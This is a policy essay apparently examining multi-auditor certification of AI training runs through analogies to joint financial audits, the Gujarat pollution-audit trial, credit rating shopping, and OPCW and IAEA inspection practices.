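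In both cases, responsibility was also less clear than it should be with a single certifier, which can't assume that another certifier has checked the difficult part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineers, its management and the FAA's oversight. The women with PIP implants had only one certifier to pursue, but the courts took until 2023 to settle the main question of its liability.

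A second certifier could choose a few safety-critical parts for itself, test those independently, and accept the first certifier's work on the rest instead of repeating it. EASA's original approval of the 737 MAX came close to this, but EASA relied on others to tell it which parts were critical.

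## Company accounts: one audit firm or two

France requires its large companies to have two audit firms sign one opinion on their accounts, while most countries require only one firm. This makes financial audit the closest existing comparison to joint certification of a training run. Most studies find that two firms cost more than one, and researchers have not reliably shown that two do better work.

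### How two firms sign one opinion

French listed companies have needed two auditors since 1966. The French audit regulator H2A (formerly H3C) reports in *Rapport de suivi du marché 2025* (2025) that the rule now covers every company that must publish consolidated accounts, which combine those of a parent company and its subsidiaries. It also covers banks, finance companies and investment firms above certain sizes.

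H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022) describes how two firms audit a company together. Both firms study the company, judge where serious errors are most likely, and decide how large an error would have to be to matter. They then divide the detailed checks. The regulator presumes that a split of hours and fees within 60–40 is balanced and that one beyond 70–30 is not. Each firm reviews the other's evidence and conclusions, and both discuss the main problems with the company's management. The firms regularly adjust how they divide the work so that each keeps an overall understanding of the company.

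For most items, therefore, one firm does the testing and the other reviews it on paper. Two auditors of a training run could similarly replay different segments and review each other's records.

If the two firms disagree, the French standard requires them to state this in their report, according to French Business Law's *Article A823-3*. This happens extremely rarely. A dissenting firm cannot block the report the way it could under a two-of-two threshold, but readers learn about its objection.

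Unless the report states a disagreement, French law treats both firms as holding the same opinion. Someone who loses money because of a shared fault can claim the full amount from either firm, which can then recover the other's share. This gives each firm a financial reason to care about the other's work. Each firm's disciplinary penalties depend on its own conduct.

A witness at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale said three rules had together improved French audits: the requirement for a second auditor, a minimum term of six years, and a ban on resigning during that term. The long term protects an auditor who objects, because the company cannot replace the firm the next year.

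In a shared audit, by contrast, one firm audits parts of a group and reports to another, which alone signs the opinion. Forvis Mazars stresses this difference in *Joint Audit in the UK*, though the firm gains work from joint audits. A full second opinion would go further than either arrangement, with two firms each doing all the work. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) call this a "double audit" in *Joint Audit*.

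### Denmark's "lunch auditors"

Denmark required two auditors for listed companies from 1930 until 2005, but did not specify how they should divide the work. In one survey, one of the two firms received more than 80% of the fees in over half of the audits.

H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes the extreme case, which Danes called the "lunch auditor", in which one firm did the entire audit while the other attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. This was apparently not widespread, but it damaged the reputation of joint audits.

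A 1993 report found that at 20 of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession banned such pairs that year, and in 2007 it adopted a standard that required a balanced division of work. The regulator has since prioritized that balance, and the firms' reviews of each other, in its inspections.

When Denmark made the second auditor optional, 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor in the first year, and 98% did by 2019. Companies might drop even a useful second auditor, because they pay for the audit while investors and lenders get much of the benefit.

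### How a second auditor can weaken the evidence

An auditor who saves effort by relying on another auditor's work is free-riding. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) models this problem for one large firm, two large firms, and a large firm paired with a small one. It assumes that a large firm can collect precise evidence more cheaply than a small one, and that it bears more of the loss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

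An example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Precision means how narrowly the evidence limits what the true figures could be. Suppose each unit of precision reduces the auditors' expected losses by 12, and q units cost a large firm q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A large firm working alone collects 12 units, because any more would cost more than it saves.

If two large firms share the losses equally, each saves only 6 per unit and stops at 6 units. Now suppose a large firm has a small partner whose costs are twice as high, and the large firm bears two-thirds of the losses. The large firm saves 8 per unit and the small one saves 4:

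| Auditors | Units from each | Total precision | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Two large firms | 6 and 6 | 12 | 36 |
| One large and one small | 8 and 2 | 10 | 36 |

Two large firms auditing together are as precise as one large firm and cost less, because neither has to do the last, most expensive part of the work. When a large firm is paired with a small one, the large firm does a third less work than it would alone, and the small firm does too little to make up the difference.

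In the model, pairing a large firm with a small one always produces less precise evidence than using one large firm. The difference is small if the two firms have similar costs or if the large one bears nearly all the losses. Deng and colleagues find that fees also fall when the small firm is almost as efficient as the large one and the large one bears a large share of the losses.

The model leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could cancel the savings. In the model, each firm also chooses its own effort, whereas French rules limit how unevenly the firms can divide the work. Organisers of a joint training audit could likewise set a minimum number of replays for each auditor.

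Adding a second firm can also affect the auditors' independence. The two firms might compete to please the company, hoping to keep the contract or sell it other services. But a company that wants a false opinion has to persuade both firms. The model of free-riding does not show which effect is stronger.

### Do two firms do better work?

Researchers cannot see how many errors an audit missed, so they usually look for signs that managers manipulated profits. The most common sign is unusually large accruals, the part of profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. For example, a company can raise this year's profit by recording a sale before the customer pays.

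One measure compares a company's working capital, roughly what customers owe it plus its stock minus what it owes in the short term, with the amount expected from its sales. Suppose working capital was 20 last year on sales of 100. If sales rise to 110, working capital should be about 22. If it is 27, the abnormal part is 5, or 2.5% of the company's assets if those total 200. A large difference may indicate manipulation, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as a big order in December.

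*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) studied 467 listed French companies in 2003, all of which had two auditors. Abnormal accruals that raised profits were smaller at companies with one auditor from the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) than at companies with none, and the difference was greater at companies with two. Because the study compares different pairs of auditors, it cannot show whether two firms are better than one. Companies also chose their auditors, and those with less family control were more likely to choose a Big Four firm.

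Denmark allows a more direct comparison, because its companies could drop the second auditor after 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) compared joint and single audits of listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010. Joint audits had higher fees but showed no significant difference in abnormal accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, surveyed Danish finance directors and tested accruals in the year of the change and the next two years. They found no evidence in either the directors' views or the accruals that joint audits were better.

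These Danish results may reflect a badly designed system more than the effects of joint audits in general. If one firm did most of the work before 2005, dropping the other would have changed little.

Research on Sweden, where companies could choose whether to have a second auditor, was more favourable. In a study that Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues review, Swedish companies with joint audits had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings. However, careful companies might be more likely to pay for a second auditor, which would produce the same pattern even if that auditor contributed nothing.

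*Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) compared large French companies with those in 15 other European countries, using 2,013 annual observations from 2009 to 2016, 282 of them French. Abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of assets in France and 2.6% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for factors such as size and debt. French companies had significantly lower abnormal accruals when the study left out Britain and Ireland, but not when it compared France only with the countries whose legal systems were most similar.

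Their second measure, small rises in profit, was less favourable to France. Managers may adjust the accounts just enough to show a small rise if they want to avoid reporting a fall. The odds of a rise of 2% or less were about 2.4 times as high for French companies as for the others. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of worse audits, though they accept that other national differences could explain it. The difference was somewhat larger where a Big Four firm worked with a smaller one, as the free-riding model predicts.

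The newest studies do not settle the question. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) found in a large European sample that higher audit fees in France went together with lower audit risk. They also measured audit quality by auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail, and concluded that joint audits improve quality. *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) compares six kinds of auditor pair at 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia from 2014 to 2023. Most kinds of pair did not differ significantly in quality, even when one firm specialised in the company's industry. This is some evidence that pairing a large firm with a small one does not cause serious problems, but the study includes no companies with a single auditor for comparison.

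Together, these studies make a large, general improvement from a second firm unlikely, but their measures are too crude to rule out a smaller one. The measures could also miss a benefit that appears only in rare cases of fraud.

### The price of the second firm

Two firms share the work of a joint audit, so fees should rise by much less than 100%. H3C cites estimates of 10% to 30%. *Joint Audit*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), compares 110 large French companies with Britain's FTSE 100 in 2017. It finds that audits cost 10–28% more in France for all but the largest companies.

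Another comparison found larger gaps. In The CFO's *Joint audits*, researchers report that French companies with two Big Four auditors paid about 40% more for audits than British companies and about 80% more than Italian ones. Some of these gaps may come from other national rules, such as France's fixed six-year terms for auditors.

In Denmark, dropping the second firm seems to have saved companies less. An early version of Holm and Thinggaard's study followed 117 companies and found a discount only in the first year after they switched to one firm. The remaining auditor may have cut its price to win the whole contract, rather than because the audit took less work.

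### Failures with two auditors and with one

The best-known success of joint audits involves the French media group Vivendi Universal. In the early 2000s, the smaller of its two auditors, Salustro Reydel, rejected the company's accounting for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB, which the larger auditor, Arthur Andersen, had accepted. France's stock market regulator agreed with Salustro that the accounting was wrong.

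Having two auditors did not prevent the scandal at Nordisk Fjer, a listed Danish company. Between 1984 and 1990 it changed its accounting principles 32 times and its auditors eight times. Requiring two auditors to sign offers little protection if the company can keep replacing them.

The British construction company Carillion had one auditor, KPMG. Four months after KPMG approved the 2016 accounts, Carillion cut the value of its contracts by as much as its previous seven years of profits combined. It collapsed in January 2018. A second firm might have challenged the valuations, but valuing a long construction contract requires judgement, and two firms relying on the same management forecasts could have made the same mistake.

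### Britain chooses a shared audit

After Carillion collapsed, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the audit market and in April 2019 recommended mandatory joint audits, mainly to help smaller firms grow and give companies more choice. In 2015 the Big Four had 84% of the audits of banks, insurers and listed companies in Britain, compared with 52% in France. But the Big Four and Mazars together still received 88% of the French fees for this work in 2018, leaving relatively little for smaller firms.

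*Shared and joint audits*, from the accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), reports that many larger audit firms objected to the cost and duplication. The competition authority replied that investors might accept lower returns from companies with better audits, which would offset some of the cost.

In 2021 the government proposed shared audits instead. Large listed companies would have to either appoint a smaller firm as their main auditor or give one a meaningful part of the work. This would train more firms for large audits while leaving one firm responsible for the opinion. The same arrangement could help if too few organisations could audit a frontier training run, but a developer that deceived the lead auditor might still get its certificate.

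The British plan needed legislation. Ministers promised a draft bill in 2024, but Parliament had not passed one by the start of 2026.

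## Who chooses and pays the auditors: pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

French companies choose and pay both of their auditors, so comparing one audit firm with two cannot show what would happen if someone else chose and paid them. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories still had one pollution auditor each but no longer appointed or paid it, and false reports fell by about four-fifths. Before the 2008 financial crisis, most mortgage securities had two or more credit ratings, but the seller chose and paid every agency, and the ratings failed together.

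### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditors, who visit in three seasons to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Because the court foresaw a conflict of interest, an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

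Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards had failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

### The trial

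The trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, picked at random, were audited under new rules and the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories, repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

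Near the end of the second year the colleges repeated measurements in both groups. "Just below the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

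Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59% of them exceeded it. The new rules did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported a suspiciously large number of dust readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the factory was under the new rules. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that does not explain the result.

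Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's enforcement, which meant that honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

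### What the trial could not separate

The researchers made all the changes as one package because they had too few factories to test each change alone. Tying pay to accuracy may have had its own effect, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Something else could have changed at the same time, though. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not randomly assigned.

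The trial also did not show that one auditor is enough, because the colleges provided a second measurement. But they repeated only a fifth of the readings and had no vote on the report, so they cost far less than a second full audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per factory, including new pollution equipment, and had benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

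Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors without influence from auditors or officials, and factories pay a fixed cost. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports no evaluation of the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. National rules followed in August 2025, and these also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

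It would be harder to assign auditors at random to frontier AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations could audit a frontier training run. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind.

Repeat checks should transfer well to claims about a declared computation, which a second auditor can replay, but badly to judgements about safety practice.

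### How sellers shopped for ratings

A bank can pool many loans and sell claims on the pool in layers, called tranches, with the lowest tranche taking the first losses. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and nothing is recovered from a loan that defaults. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that the top tranche loses money is about 2 in 100 million. If all the borrowers default together or not at all, the chance is 1 in 20. The rating of the top tranche therefore depends heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults.

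The seller paid the agencies that made these estimates, chiefly Moody's, S&P and Fitch. *Rating Shopping or Catering* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how a bank could tell one agency about another's preliminary opinion, and could pay a small fee to drop an agency and keep its opinion hidden. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis about refusing a questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings (the highest grade) that the deal needed.

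This practice, known as rating shopping, can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating, and the seller publishes only the ratings it likes:

| Agencies the seller can try | Chance of getting one top rating | Chance of getting two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% |

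The same problem would weaken a threshold for certifying AI training. With honest auditors who each miss a violation 10% of the time, a five-of-seven rule issues a false certificate 0.02% of the time. If the developer could approach 20 such auditors and publish any five approvals, it would get a false certificate about 4% of the time. The rule therefore has to specify the seven auditors before any of them reports.

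### Did a second rating help?

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. By February 2009 financial institutions had written off $520 billion. About 42% of that came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by other securities, most of them based on housing.

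Benmelech and Dlugosz examined about 30,000 of the securities inside such pools. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of those with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. But after allowing for the type of security and its year of issue, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with one rating were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two, though this estimate is imprecise, and those with three were 2.7 points more likely. Among securities that started as AAA, having only one rating raised the risk by 13.8 points, perhaps because some sellers could find only one willing agency. More than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, however, so single ratings cannot explain most of the collapse.

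Griffin and colleagues got the opposite result for 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. Investors accepted slightly lower interest on AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated, yet the odds of default were about a third as high for CDOs that just one of the two had rated. The studies differ in that Griffin and colleagues tracked the CDOs themselves rather than the securities inside them, and their ratings data run to June 2010, after many more downgrades.

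Neither study shows that a second rating caused better or worse results. Only 11% of the CDOs lacked a rating from one of the two main agencies, and sellers may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals. But the studies give little reason to trust a security more because two paid agencies approved it. Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink, in *Do Multiple Credit Ratings Signal Complexity*, found that AAA mortgage securities with more ratings had higher funding costs in Europe before 2007, possibly because investors were suspicious of the extra ratings.

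### Agreement without collusion

Benmelech and Dlugosz think it unlikely that the agencies colluded. They put much of the blame on statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a general slump. S&P's model for pools of corporate debt, for example, assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Competition might also have pushed each agency towards a model that produced high ratings cheaply.

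Griffin and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's models for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates differed by 30% on average for default probability and by 57% for correlation. But in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value were rated AAA by both.

The agencies closed much of the gap through adjustments outside their models. If Moody's model allowed 10% more of a CDO to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P typically added about 7% to its own model's figure. Moody's also moved towards S&P, though by less. The adjusted CDOs later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the agencies did not have good reasons to depart from their models. When S&P had initially judged the loans riskier than Moody's had, it also cut its rating further than Moody's did once the crisis came.

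Griffin and colleagues call this rating catering, where an agency relaxes its standards to match a more lenient rival because it fears losing business. Catering is particularly damaging to joint certification because it removes the disagreement that would have warned outsiders. The agencies' models differed in useful ways in their assumptions, but buyers saw two identical grades. The two explanations are compatible, since agencies could disagree about many details and still all underestimate the effect of a national housing slump.

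More competition among rating agencies does not necessarily improve ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became more generous and less informative after Fitch challenged Moody's and S&P.

### Europe's two-agency rule

Since 2013, EU law has required anyone seeking a rating for a structured product, such as a CDO, to appoint at least two agencies that work independently of each other. Under the text published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, neither agency may own shares in the other, control it, appoint its board members or share board members with it. The seller still chooses and pays both. Moody's and S&P would presumably have met these conditions in 2006, so the rule would not have prevented the failures that Griffin and colleagues describe.

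The European Commission's *Study on the State of the Credit Rating Market* (2016) found that the rule had some impact but an unclear effect on competition. Investors generally preferred the large agencies and thought small ones did poorer work. Later that year, the Commission reported that there were still too few agencies for competition to work effectively.

Karimov (2024) published a longer evaluation in *Effectiveness of EU CRA regulations in curbing rating shopping and catering*, a policy brief from the finance forum SUERF. Before the crisis, investors in asset-backed securities demanded higher interest when rating agencies agreed, apparently because they suspected catering. After the crisis they no longer demanded this premium, and Karimov concludes that catering seems to have disappeared. This evidence is indirect, because investors may have stopped worrying too soon.

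The reforms did less to stop sellers from shopping for ratings. Sellers can still suppress a rating, and they can approach three or more agencies to get two ratings they like. By 2018, 80% of new issues had two ratings, but this was not due to the rule alone, because the European Central Bank already required two ratings for securities that banks used in its lending operations.

### Remedies for different kinds of influence

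Repeat checks raise the bribe a client must pay for a false report. Suppose checkers repeat a fifth of all audits, and an auditor caught lying would lose future work worth $20,000. The expected loss from lying is $4,000, so the bribe would have to exceed that. The Gujarat trial supports repeat checks, but only in combination with the other remedies. The checkers must also be hard to bribe, for example because they have no other business with the client.

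Shopping for a lenient auditor needs a different remedy: taking the choice away from the client. Where that is impractical, a rule could require the client to disclose every auditor it approached. Economic theory suggests that this can work when the auditors are honest, because outsiders can draw conclusions from missing reports. It would not help if the auditors were catering to the client.

Even without a bargain, an auditor may also shade its findings because it hopes for another contract. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Gujarat's central fund removed this dependence on the client, but it made auditors dependent on whoever controlled the fund, which in the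 trial was a group of researchers. A government that controlled a fund for AI audits could favour auditors who approved domestic developers.

Convergence between auditors is the hardest of these problems to fix, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Each auditor could commit to its first findings before it learns the others', then publish those findings and any later changes, with reasons. Griffin and colleagues similarly recommend that rating agencies disclose their assumptions, their fees and every adjustment made outside the model. There is good evidence that the agencies' ratings converged, but much less evidence that disclosure would have prevented this.

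## Chemical weapons samples and nuclear inspections: separate laboratories and inspectorates

In Gujarat, staff from the engineering colleges could return to a factory and measure its pollution again. Chemical weapons inspectors may get only one chance to take a sample, because the chemical breaks down or someone cleans the site. They divide the sample and send portions to at least two laboratories, which analyse them separately. Nuclear inspectorates in Europe and South America also share much of the evidence collection, but each draws its own conclusions.

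### From one sample to several laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected country's staff normally take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the country may keep a portion. If the inspectors want an outside analysis, the OPCW's Director-General chooses at least two laboratories from an approved list, so the inspected country cannot choose a lenient one.

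The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes how inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected country, two are for on-site analysis, and five are for outside laboratories.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a 2003 rehearsal of the rest of the procedure. The team leader divided a liquid into vials in Singapore, sealed them and sent them to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weighed the vials. They had already made a control, which contained a known chemical, and a blank, which contained none of the chemicals listed in the treaty. Both looked the same as the liquid from Singapore. The staff packed three containers, each with one vial of each liquid, and escorts took these to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. Fibre-optic seals would have revealed any tampering on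 the way.

The laboratories could not tell the vials apart. The control tested whether a laboratory would miss a chemical, and the blank tested whether it would report one that was not there, perhaps because of contaminated equipment. All three laboratories passed both checks and found the same listed chemical in the real sample. One found a second listed chemical after greatly concentrating the liquid. The OPCW still considered the results consistent, since a more sensitive analysis can detect additional chemicals without contradicting the others.

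The annex requires two analyses but sets no threshold for agreement or procedure for handling conflicting results. The OPCW Secretariat compiles the findings and describes each laboratory's methods in the inspection report. This process is closer to publishing several auditors' reports than to counting their votes.

The OPCW can also keep the laboratories from influencing each other. In 2013 it sent tissue from a woman who had died after a suspected attack in Syria to one laboratory in Germany and one in the Netherlands. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans et al., 2017) reports that neither laboratory knew the other was involved and that each used its own procedures. They found several traces that the nerve agent sarin leaves in the body. A few close chemical relatives of sarin could have left the same traces, and a third laboratory testing for those traces would have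 faced the same ambiguity.

National law can limit this independence. The US Senate ratified the treaty on condition that no sample collected in the United States leaves the country. Two American laboratories are on the approved list, so an inspection in the United States could satisfy the two-laboratory rule, but both laboratories work for the US government.

### How laboratories qualify, and how often they fail

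Under the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. Its three latest ratings must be three A's, or two A's and a B. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Four of them were suspended, which meant they received no real samples.

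In each of two recent tests, the organisers hid seven chemicals in the samples. A laboratory had to name each chemical and supply enough data to prove it was there. OPCW (2025) and OPCW (2026) give these results, which leave out the laboratories that helped to run the tests:

| Rating | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| A: proved all seven | 2 | 12 |
| B: proved six | 2 | 8 |
| C: proved four or five | 8 | 3 |
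| D: proved three or fewer | 3 | 2 |
| F: false positive or late report | 2 | 0 |

A laboratory that reports even one false positive gets an F, however many chemicals it identifies correctly, because in a real case the error could lead to a false accusation against a country. Such errors used to be more common. OPCW (2010) reports that three of 22 laboratories failed a test that year because they named chemicals that were not in the samples.

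The laboratories also tended to make the same mistakes. At least 11 of the 16 that reported on time in the 57th test missed the same chemical. If two of those 16 were picked at random, both would have missed it nearly half the time. In the 58th test, nine of 25 failed to prove that one chemical was present. Many of these laboratories were not on the approved list, and the three listed ones that missed the chemical in the 57th test now have ratings too low to receive real samples. But one of the three, in Poland, had earned an A in each of its two previous tests.

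Shared reference data can cause such errors. Most laboratories begin by comparing a chemical's mass spectrum, a kind of fingerprint, with those in a published library. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which this comparison identified one chemical with 85% probability. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory then made that chemical, analysed it, and found that its spectrum did not match. The library entry was wrong, and the sample really contained a breakdown product of mustard gas. Every laboratory that trusted the entry would have reached the same wrong answer.

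Organisers of joint training audits could copy both the tests and the controls. They could mix known genuine segments and deliberately falsified ones with the segments from the real run that they send to auditors. This would measure the auditors' mistakes during the audit itself, whereas the planted flags in the proof-of-learning scheme mainly expose auditors who skip the work.

### Salisbury, 2018

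In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, a type developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain asked the OPCW to check the finding.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) says that its team took blood from all three victims and collected samples from contaminated places. The team also requested portions of the samples British officials had taken earlier, to compare with its own. Britain's representative said in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (Wilson, 2018) that the team used only its own equipment. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. All four found the nerve agent, and the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification.

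Two days after the summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the samples contained BZ, a drug that temporarily incapacitates people and had been in Western arsenals. He also named one of the laboratories, Spiez in Switzerland. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes the reply from the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, who said that an ingredient of BZ was in the control sample the OPCW had prepared, and that the laboratories had correctly reported it. He said they had found no other chemical in the Salisbury samples.

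Üzümcü's explanation fits the procedure. A laboratory cannot tell which vial is the control, so its report lists the control's contents alongside everything else. Someone who saw only that report could misread or misuse it.

However, other countries had to trust the Secretariat about which vial was which. The OPCW does not give them the laboratories' full reports, to keep the laboratories' identities secret, and Spiez's contract prevented it from confirming or denying Lavrov's claim. Before the laboratories reported, the Secretariat could have published a cryptographic commitment to the list of vials, with a random number added so that nobody could guess the contents. By revealing the list later, it could have shown that it had not relabelled a vial after seeing the results.

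That might not have satisfied Russia, whose London embassy had said Russia would accept the results only if its own experts took part. Wilson acknowledged that neither the British nor the OPCW analysis identified who had made the agent. Britain's case against Russia rested on other evidence, including intelligence.

### Two nuclear inspectorates in one plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the European Union, a second body, Euratom, inspects the same plants under European law. Before 1992, IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom's inspectors at work or joined them in a single team.

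Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes how much work the IAEA and Euratom duplicated. A single fuel plant could take 650 person-days of IAEA inspection a year. In 1990 the two bodies together probably took more than 600 samples, about twice as many as they needed, and analysed them in separate laboratories. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

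In April 1992, the IAEA and Euratom signed an agreement under which they began to share instruments, laboratories and training. They also adopted the principle of "one job, one person", with quality checks so that both could rely on the result. At ordinary power reactors, one inspector from either body can make a quarterly visit. Euratom's staff can install and remove sealed cameras fitted with devices that record where the cameras have been, and both bodies review the footage together in Luxembourg.

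The IAEA's work at one German fuel plant fell from 450 inspector-days a year to 65. Across the countries covered by the agreement, it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, say that the inspections remained effective, but they report no test of whether the new system was as likely as the old one to detect a diversion.

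Each body still has to judge the evidence for itself. In 1973 the IAEA described its conclusion as a statement of how much material is unaccounted for, in which part of a plant, over what period, and how accurate that figure is. For example, if a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 380, it should have 1,020 left. If inspectors measure 1,017, the missing 3 kilograms are no sign of theft when the measurement error is 5 kilograms either way. Euratom and the IAEA can use the same measurements and still disagree about how large the error is or whether a gap needs investigation.

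Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, so the inspectors have a reason to be suspicious of the nuclear programme they are checking. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA have an agreement under which the two inspectorates coordinate their visits and share equipment such as cameras and seals, but the IAEA still reaches its own conclusions.

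### The weakness of a single collection

If an inspector takes soil from the wrong spot, or someone has tampered with a shared camera, every later analysis starts from bad evidence. Say that a sample misses the contamination 10% of the time, and that a laboratory fails to detect the chemical in a good sample 5% of the time. Assume that these errors are independent and that a finding by any one laboratory is enough to start an investigation:

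| Arrangement | Chance of missing the chemical |
|---|---|
| One sample, two laboratories | 10.2% |
| One sample, five laboratories | 10.0% |
| Two samples taken separately, one laboratory each | 2.1% |

Collecting a second set of samples helps far more here than adding three laboratories. Later in 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning, the same nerve agent poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury. OPCW (2018) reports that its team collected new samples there and that the laboratories found the same chemical. One contaminated sample could not easily explain both results.

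The OPCW cannot always control how samples are collected. OPCW (2018) reports that after an alleged attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, its team took all the environmental samples in the town, with Syrian officials present. But the team also received samples from other people in a neighbouring country. Seals can protect those samples only after they are handed over.

Retesting a stored portion of a sample also has limits. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) warns that the original chemical may disappear within weeks or months. Its breakdown products usually remain, but they too may become undetectable in a very weak sample. The board asked for more work on how inspectors handle samples just after collection and while dividing them. It also claimed that designated laboratories' findings will always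 be scientifically accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their test results.

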